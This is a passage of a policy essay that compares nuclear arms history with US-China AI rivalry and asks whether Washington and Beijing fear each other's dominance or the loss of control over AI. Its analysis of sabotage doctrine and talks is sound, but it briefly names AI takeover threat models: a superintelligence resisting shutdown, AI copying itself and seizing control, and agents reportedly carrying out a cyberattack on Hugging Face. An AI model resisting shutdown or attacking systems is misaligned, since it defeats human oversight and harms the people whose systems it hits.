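| Nuclear winter, 1980s | Shared harm, among other motives | Some arms cuts | No | Treaties with inspections |

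### The Soviet bomb

Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and some Americans wanted to keep that monopoly by force. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the nuclear programme of any country that was not a firm ally. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann's survey of attacks that states made or considered, reports that calls for a strike continued into the 1950s.

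No president acted on these calls. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and knew little about where the Soviet sites were, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. A 1950 review of American strategy concluded that even a powerful nuclear attack would not make Moscow surrender, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The danger had also seemed distant. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the CIA still thought that bomb would most likely arrive in mid-1953.

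The United States did offer an assurance in the Baruch Plan of 1946. It would give up its bombs once an international authority was in control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, and neither could force the other to follow if it went first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have drawn from this history, reports Boudreaux's conclusion that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

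Fear of Soviet power did not restrain the American programme. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They argued partly from shared harm, since the bomb's destructive power would have no natural limit. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, mainly because the Soviet Union might build one too.

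Soviet spies had already learned a great deal from Los Alamos, the secret laboratory where the first bombs were designed. The review also reports that this failure of secrecy leads the philosopher Toby Ord to reject plans to postpone AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. He argues that key ideas would leak and rivals would be so close behind that the leader would have hardly any time for safety work.

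### The Chinese bomb

President Kennedy came closer to attacking China's programme. Fuhrmann writes that Kennedy's options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would join or at least accept action against China. Khrushchev was not interested.

The following year, a State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power and that an attack would probably only delay it. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one the next month and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first.

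That promise came too late to influence the decision. American officials held back because they expected that an attack would have serious drawbacks and achieve little, and because they came to think they could live with a Chinese bomb. In the strike condition, L had shrunk. They turned out to be right, since neither the Soviet nor the Chinese bomb gave its owner a decisive advantage over the United States. A government facing a rival's superintelligence could not count on a similar result, because a second country's bomb reduces the first country's lead, whereas a lead in AI might keep growing.

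### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the attack, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost.

Iraq had already given the standard assurances. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use only, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had placed it under inspection. But inspectors could report only what they found while Iraq let them in, and Israel did not trust Iraq to keep admitting them.

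Israel was also running out of time. Its government said that bombing the reactor once it was running would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad, so concern about harm to civilians became a reason to attack sooner.

The raid destroyed its target, but scholars still disagree about how much it achieved. Iraq switched to enriching uranium in secret. When the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during the 1991 Gulf War, it missed some, partly because American planners did not know they existed or where they were.

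In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was secretly building a reactor with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because an attack without warning or public justification "would create severe blowback". Israel carried out its own attack that September and destroyed the reactor. Few governments condemned the attack, and Syria bulldozed the ruins. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each depended on a single vital site and that neither was close to having a bomb. An AI industry spread over hundreds of data centres would be a much harder target.

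Israel was already a nuclear power on both occasions, and it attacked to stop a weaker enemy from catching up. This fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that a state is more likely to use force to preserve a nuclear monopoly than to prevent one. States that were behind, or feared they were, have attacked mainly during wars already under way. Britain and its allies repeatedly attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. Iran bombed Osirak in 1980 but caused only minor damage, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 but missed. Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona in 1967, and Libya later looked for partners to attack it, but neither did.

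MAIM relies partly on a weaker state being willing to sabotage a stronger one in peacetime. Nuclear history gives little support for that, although a weaker state facing a rival's decisive advantage in AI would have a stronger motive than Egypt or Libya had.

### The attacks on Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Seventeen months later, inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. The agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. It also could not account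 for Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, which International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts at 441 kilograms.

The attack seriously damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but it also left the attackers knowing less about what remained. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison between disabling an AI project and American action against Iran is therefore less encouraging than when they made it, especially for someone who fears losing control and wants to know what a rival's project is doing.

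After the June campaign, President Trump described Iran's nuclear programme as obliterated, but in February 2026 he said that Iran had restarted it. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began a much larger war, in which Iran's supreme leader was killed on the first day. American officials gave several reasons for the war, including the nuclear programme, Iran's missiles and regime change, so fear of an Iranian bomb cannot explain it by itself.

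Iran attacked American bases and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, retaliation of a kind Fuhrmann had warned about years earlier. The blockade caused a global fuel crisis, and by November the war had cost the United States an estimated $48.3 billion in military spending. The attackers had accepted a high K to stop a country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that under the draft, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. Iran had reason to doubt this kind of assurance, because it had accepted limits and inspections in a 2015 agreement and the United States withdrew in 2018 even though Iran was complying.

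The ceasefire collapsed in July. Salem (2026) reports for CNN, in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, that the two sides were talking again by November. But Trump said he did not need a deal, and Iranian officials refused to send their uranium abroad. In *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Murphy (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors. The four countries were now seeking through diplomacy the information that force had not given them.

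### What the statistics show

For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They then used statistical analysis to find out what made these cases more likely. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe it as the first study of the question to use a large number of observations.

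The study found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had previously fought a violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated effect of violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which would be unlikely to appear by chance. Fox and colleagues got the same figure in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the original researchers classified each case correctly.

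The study found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. This is surprising because Fuhrmann gives examples of both. The prospect of serious military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and Indian officials decided against attacking a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because they expected international condemnation.

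Part of the explanation may be that the data include plans that leaders abandoned. A government that prepares an attack and then loses its nerve has still seriously considered one. The threat of retaliation could therefore do little to stop governments from planning attacks but still stop some from carrying them out. Similarly, according to an article on Good Authority, a political science website, attacks on Iran were less likely than media coverage at the time implied, and most attacks on nuclear sites took place during wars that were already under way.

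The attacks on Syria and Iran came after the period the data cover, and both fit the pattern. Each target was an autocracy with a history of violent conflict with its attacker. Fuhrmann also observes that Israel never attacked Algeria, which may have wanted the bomb but had not fought a major war with Israel. Apparently the attacker had to fear the government that would own the weapons as well as the weapons programme itself.

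By this pattern, an American attack on a Chinese AI project should be more likely than a Chinese attack on an American one. The two countries fought each other in Korea and have conflicting interests, but only China is an autocracy. However, every target in the data lacked nuclear weapons, so the finding about retaliation is weak evidence about two countries that could destroy each other's cities.

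The timing of attacks also fits the idea of a closing window. In a separate comparison of many countries, published by the Rising Powers Initiative, a state's risk of being attacked rose as it got closer to having a nuclear weapon, especially if it had a territorial dispute. The risk fell sharply once the state had the weapon, though not below that of states that had never sought one.

### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban

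In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died later that year. Scientists soon found strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests, in milk and children's teeth in countries far from any test site.

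Fallout from nuclear tests harmed the testing country's own people as well as everyone else, so it gave governments a reason to limit their own programmes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States quickly followed. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

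The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did not slow the arms race much. Underground tests remained legal, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. To win over American military leaders, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing. The governments removed most of the shared harm while giving up very little military power.

Verification also explains why the ban was partial. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, but could not easily tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

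Both governments had reasons besides fallout for wanting a ban. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened them into looking for ways to reduce tension, and they hoped a ban would make it harder for other countries, above all China, to develop nuclear weapons. Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate the treaty in July 1963 when he asked about joint action against China's programme. He was therefore trying to limit a shared harm and to stop a rival from gaining power on the same trip.

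Public concern about fallout probably explains why the treaty covered the atmosphere, since an agreement aimed only at the arms race would have needed to cover underground tests. A state may also give up a dangerous weapon entirely if it has a good substitute. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. Governments afraid of losing control of AI might similarly accept safety rules that let them stay competitive. Persuading them to give up superintelligence would be much harder if they believed nothing else could provide the same power.

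### Nuclear winter

In 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a *nuclear winter*, with freezing temperatures and failed harvests far from the war. A country that destroyed its enemy without being hit in return might then starve. Winning a race to build AI would likewise not protect a country from an AI it could not control.

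The discovery of nuclear winter played a key role in Cold War arms cuts, according to Rutgers' *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War*, which summarises an article on the subject. Some evidence supports this. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, later said that the research had been a great stimulus to him. In 1987 he and President Reagan agreed to abolish a class of missiles, and a 1991 treaty limited each side's long-range nuclear forces.

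But both leaders had other reasons. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons because the Soviet economy was struggling, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had shown him what radioactive contamination could do. Reagan had hated the idea of nuclear war for years. His Defense Department acknowledged in 1985 that a nuclear winter was possible, and treated this as another argument for its existing policies, including missile defence. Later climate models predicted less severe cooling than the first ones, which gave officials a reason to wait.

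The size of the cuts is the best evidence that fear of nuclear winter was not their main cause. The 1991 treaty still allowed each side about 6,000 warheads, far more than enough to burn hundreds of cities. Governments guided mainly by that fear should have tried to get below the number that could cause a nuclear winter. The cuts make more sense as an attempt to save money and end a hostile relationship, with the fear of shared harm helping leaders justify a choice they already wanted to make.

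Nor did the restraint last. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

### Why the danger brought no lasting common action

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall offers an explanation that builds on Nathan Sears's work on why states so often fail at macrosecuritisation. Macrosecuritisation means persuading people to treat something as a threat to all humanity that calls for extraordinary measures.

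When nuclear weapons were new and few, people did not agree that they threatened everyone. Rendall writes in his own summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, that leading scientists and many politicians called for international control or even a world government. But Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances depended on the bomb, which made it hard to give up. This is an example of the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how harmful it will be.

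Nuclear weapons also seemed useful, and many people believe they make major wars rarer, though a war would be much worse if deterrence ever failed. The benefit goes to people alive today, while much of the risk falls on other countries and later generations. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the risk during a president's four-year term would be about 4%. Each president might find that tolerable and leave the problem to the next, but over a century the risk would be 63%.

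Rendall does not think the public reasons this coldly. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war was quite likely to kill them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues concluded in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and one they could do nothing about. Evidence that people fear an AI catastrophe may therefore be a poor guide to what they will ask their governments to do.

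Rendall thinks AI could follow the same course. He borrows an image from Yudkowsky and Soares in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung makes them five times richer, but the top one kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Climbing one more rung always looks like a good bet to someone who cares mostly about the near future.

The usual objection is that AI poses a *transition risk*, which ends once researchers learn to align a superintelligence, whereas nuclear weapons pose a *state risk*, which continues as long as the weapons exist. Rendall replies that alignment may turn out to be a long and messy process, and that an aligned AI might not stay aligned. If he is right, fear of losing control may not be enough to sustain restraint for decades, particularly once economies and armies depend on advanced AI. An agreement would have a better chance before they become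 dependent, although fewer people would be convinced at that stage that one was needed.

### Attacks on foreign sites because they were unsafe

No state is known to have attacked a foreign reactor or laboratory for fear of an accident there. In every raid that Fuhrmann lists, the attacker wanted to delay a weapons programme, punish a government or damage an enemy during a war.

States have had opportunities to attack foreign nuclear sites that they considered dangerous. After Chernobyl, several European governments worried about other Soviet-designed reactors. They offered money and made closure a condition of joining the European Union, and Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria shut their riskiest reactors. France tested nuclear bombs in the atmosphere over the Pacific until 1974. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, and New Zealand sent navy ships to the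 test area in protest, but neither country attacked the site.

This record doesn't prove that fear of losing control would never lead to an attack. The harm from a reactor accident or a distant test is limited, so L was small in all these cases. Bombing a working reactor would also release the radiation the attacker feared, while bombing a data centre would not release its AI. History therefore offers no direct test of Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres. It does show that when neighbours feared an accident rather than a weapon, they had time to bargain, and the owner could close the reactor without becoming less secure.

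### Where the comparison breaks down

A bomb has no goals and does nothing until someone uses it. Nuclear states have come closest to giving up control by automating part of the decision to launch, and Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. But even that system was designed to carry out its owners' orders after an attack. A superintelligence might resist being switched off, and no nuclear agreement has had to deal with a weapon that could do that.

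The physicists who worried that the first bomb might ignite the atmosphere could settle the question by calculating how fast the burning air would lose heat. AI researchers have no equivalent calculation for whether a superintelligence would stay under control.

Nuclear programmes are also easier to monitor than AI progress. They need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, and large plants that satellites can often see, whereas a better AI algorithm may leave nothing to weigh or photograph. Even with nuclear programmes, American intelligence got the date of the first Soviet bomb wrong by four years and missed some of Iraq's sites.

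Finally, most of these cases involve a strong state and a weaker one without nuclear weapons. The United States and China are more evenly matched, and each could devastate the other. The closest precedents for an attack between them are the strikes Washington considered against the Soviet Union in the 1950s and Moscow considered against China in 1969. Neither attack took place, but two cases are too few to show that a third crisis would end the same way.

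## Which fear Washington and Beijing voice and act on

A government that fears only its rival's dominance should try to slow the rival's AI and speed up its own, while one that fears losing control should also accept limits on its own projects. Whether a government accepts such limits is better evidence of what it fears than its leaders' speeches, because a leader may warn about runaway AI to hold back a competitor or talk about winning to please voters and investors.

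President Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, and his officials have adopted the term. When they promised in speeches in late 2026 to cooperate with China on super intelligence, they did not necessarily mean a system that far exceeds human ability, and they may not expect anyone to build one.

### Washington's wish to win

The White House called its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration wants "global AI dominance" and has promised to remove regulations it considers unnecessary barriers to winning.

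The plan does recommend research on how to understand and control advanced models. The stated reason is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. A government could want such research purely to have more reliable weapons than its rival. The plan also recommends using location-reporting features in chips to keep the chips out of countries such as China. The same features could help inspectors verify a halt, but the plan does not propose a halt.

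When Amodei and other industry leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump played the idea down. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. They think his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

Trump acknowledges some danger. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" but had bad elements that needed careful management. He also said the United States opposed and would not allow "any form of robust regulation". His administration has supported some safety measures, including the September accord on controls and audits that six companies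 signed, but none of them limits how fast American companies develop AI.

Wanting to win is also different from fearing defeat. Trump says the United States is already ahead, and a leader who expects to stay ahead has less reason to be afraid. Ambition, national pride and the value of the AI industry could explain his position without any fear of Chinese rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent comes closer to voicing a fear. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But this is a fear of hacking, which is much milder than a fear of losing the country's independence.

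### Chips, copying and the next Congress

Washington began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022, as a government afraid of Chinese dominance would. But it has relaxed the restrictions several times. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for the US government receiving a quarter of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

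Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That could preserve American dominance, but only if China cannot use the chips to catch up first. A government that expected the winner to rule the loser would probably not take that risk. Fear of losing control does not explain the sales any better, because they give more computing power to projects that Washington cannot inspect. Commercial interests are a simpler explanation. Business Standard reports that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had an outsized role in shaping White House policy on AI and China.

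Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened policy again, moving to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced computing power abroad. A new rule required licences for American AI chips going to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The timing was partly due to allegations of espionage and chip smuggling connected to Nvidia. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

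American officials also worry about copying. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" *distillation*, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique, while an unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason the gap between the two countries' models had narrowed. That complaint is about the size of the American lead. Someone afraid of losing control would worry more about whether the copies had adequate safeguards.

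The next Congress may push policy in both directions. Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take over in January 2027. Business Standard describes China hawks in Congress renewing their push for stricter export controls. Transformer judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although Trump would have to sign it. Voters may have had neither fear in mind, since candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Congress could regulate all of these without slowing the development of superintelligence.

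### Beijing's warnings and its rules

Chinese leaders speak much more directly about losing control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged that AI stay "under human control" during his state visit to Washington in September. He repeated the point in Shenzhen. State news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes no comparable warning from Trump, who named super intelligence, energy and farm products as areas for cooperation.

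The idea had appeared in Chinese policy before. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework whose list of risks includes AI that copies itself, acquires resources and tries to seize control from people. A revised version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

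Beijing also expresses a fear of American power in the same documents. In the 2023 initiative, it opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, an obvious reference to chip controls. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The organization could coordinate safety rules, but it would also give China influence over a technology in which the United States leads.

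China's binding AI rules address superintelligence less than its warnings would suggest. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. These rules restrain Chinese companies more than any comparable federal law restrains American ones. However, they mainly protect the Communist Party's control over what people read, and a company could obey them all while building a dangerously capable model. The Safety Governance Framework comes closer to addressing the risk of AI escaping human control, but it is only guidance and doesn't limit how capable models can be.

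China has therefore said more than the United States about losing control without showing that it would give up much to prevent it.

### Is China racing?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examines the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to gain lasting dominance, and concludes that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat.

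Technology companies do much of the lobbying. Rendall and colleagues compare them to groups in earlier arms races that had privileged information and stood to gain from a foreign threat. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false. The lobbying explanation also fits 2026 less well than earlier years, because several companies that had warned about China were by then asking for a slowdown.

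China's conduct is better support for Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI development does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Chinese leaders do not publicly talk as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. The government's AI Plus programme, announced in August 2025, sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking agree on this point. Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. They also hope that China's freely available models, though less powerful, will win users around the world.

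China has also bought few H200s. Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would presumably want every good chip it could get. China appears willing to accept slower progress now to avoid depending on the United States later.

There are other ways to read the low orders. Bessent has an interest in making American chip policy look successful. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which is why the Commerce Department wrote its November rule. If superintelligence is ten years away, building a domestic chip industry may be China's best way to win the race.

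The strongest evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the goal, and the company's $53 billion investment plan is large enough to take seriously. DeepSeek's founder has also said he wants to build AGI. If the American accusations are right, Chinese companies are going to great lengths to keep up with American models.

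However, Ó hÉigeartaigh is writing about a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance. A company can copy a competitor's model to sell a better chatbot, and its ambitions may not be its government's. The American Enterprise Institute used Alibaba's plan as evidence against a pause, much as Chinese military researchers mistook AlphaGo for a product of American state power. Both treated a company's project as its government's bid for power.

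Chinese companies are competing hard to build more capable AI, and at least one says openly that it wants superintelligence. But there is little public evidence that the Chinese state has made superintelligence a national goal or expects it to decide who dominates the world. A secret project could exist, but people who claim that it does still need evidence.

Belief in a race could still create one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. In the trust game, a government that is only moderately afraid of losing control will pause only if it is fairly sure that its rival will too, so a few speeches about winning could end its restraint.

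### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials began talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, before Trump returned to office. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI safety.

Interest in the subject grew over the summer. In mid-September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. But an ABC News headline, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), added that each country saw the other as the problem.

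The two governments describe the results somewhat differently.

| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, September | Talks about a channel for reporting serious incidents | A first dialogue on AI, held as part of trade talks |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI-related incidents |
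| Shenzhen, November | No major military action by AI without human involvement | More coordination on AI's security risks and on keeping it under human control |

The New York talks took place just before Xi's state visit. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the proposed alerts would cover AI incidents that threaten national security.

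Trump and Xi approved the channel in Washington. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "AI" throughout.

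The channel's value depends on which fear is stronger. A government that admits its AI has escaped reveals how capable that AI is and how weak its safeguards are. A government that mainly fears its rival will therefore want to keep quiet, while one that mainly fears the AI will want its rival to know quickly, because both countries may need to defend themselves. Because the two governments have not agreed on what counts as an incident, either can stay silent without breaking its word. Neither has said, for example, whether the cyberattack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would count.

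The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the dialogue's other aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them. But Trump had said at the September summit, according to the same article, that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

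The next round of the dialogue was due in November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, but Xinhua's account of that meeting does not mention a separate session. It does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

The most specific result from Shenzhen was the understanding on military AI, which Bessent announced on American television the next day. Xinhua's account of the meeting contains only Xi's general remark about human control. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

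Even a well-enforced version of the understanding would do little about either fear. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner could design a disarming strike and wait for a human to approve it, which would satisfy the rule but still give the rival what it fears. An AI that had escaped human control would not ask for approval. The understanding is more useful against a third danger, a war started by an automated system's mistake in a crisis.

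Attending the talks is also weak evidence that a government fears losing control, because one that cared only about winning would want the information the talks provide. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities.

### Threats to attack

In these official accounts, neither government threatens to attack the other's AI projects or refers to a red line such as the intelligence recursion. A state would have to announce such a line for MAIM to work as intended. Both governments could have secret plans, and public statements reveal least about the early steps on the escalation ladder because those include covert sabotage.

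American chip controls are the clearest case of one side openly trying to hold back the other's AI. They slow a rival without destroying anything, and Beijing has reason to see them as hostile. It has responded publicly by objecting and by building its own chips.

Mazarr offers one explanation for the absence of threats, which is that neither side expects a sudden and decisive defeat, since American officials assume they can stay ahead and Chinese experts foresee a long competition. He warns that this could change if a single breakthrough forced either country to confront the possibility of such a defeat. In the strike condition, L is currently small for both governments because neither seems to believe strongly in a decisive advantage.

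### Which fear fits the conduct better

Fear of rival dominance explains American conduct better than fear of losing control does. Washington restricts China's access to computing power, complains about copying and opposes limits on its own companies. The H200 sales show that commercial interests sometimes outweigh even this fear.

The answer is less clear for China, because its statements and its position in the race both favor restraint. In the earlier example of a race with a lead of 0.2, if China were behind, it would agree that nobody should build superintelligence, whatever value it put on C, because it would probably lose the race. Its support for restraint would therefore not show how much it feared an uncontrolled AI.

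In the same example, the United States would accept only if C were at least 2.23. If it put the risk of losing control at 5% instead of 15%, the threshold would rise to about 8.2. The United States could therefore refuse because it considers an uncontrolled AI a minor harm, or because it considers it a terrible but unlikely one. Trump's description of AI as almost completely good suggests he thinks the risk is low. He might also refuse because he doubts China would keep the agreement.

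Xi may sincerely fear losing control of AI. His government has raised the danger repeatedly since 2023, and a party that works so hard to control information has good reason to dislike a machine nobody can control. But his speeches are also what we would expect if he wanted to restrain a stronger competitor.

The two fears could be told apart by whether a government gives up an advantage. If Beijing capped the training of its own most advanced models, or let foreign inspectors count the chips in its data centres, it would be giving up something that a government worried only about American dominance would want to keep. The equivalent for Washington would be to slow its own companies while they were still ahead. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, they will apparently have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a tariff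 truce there.
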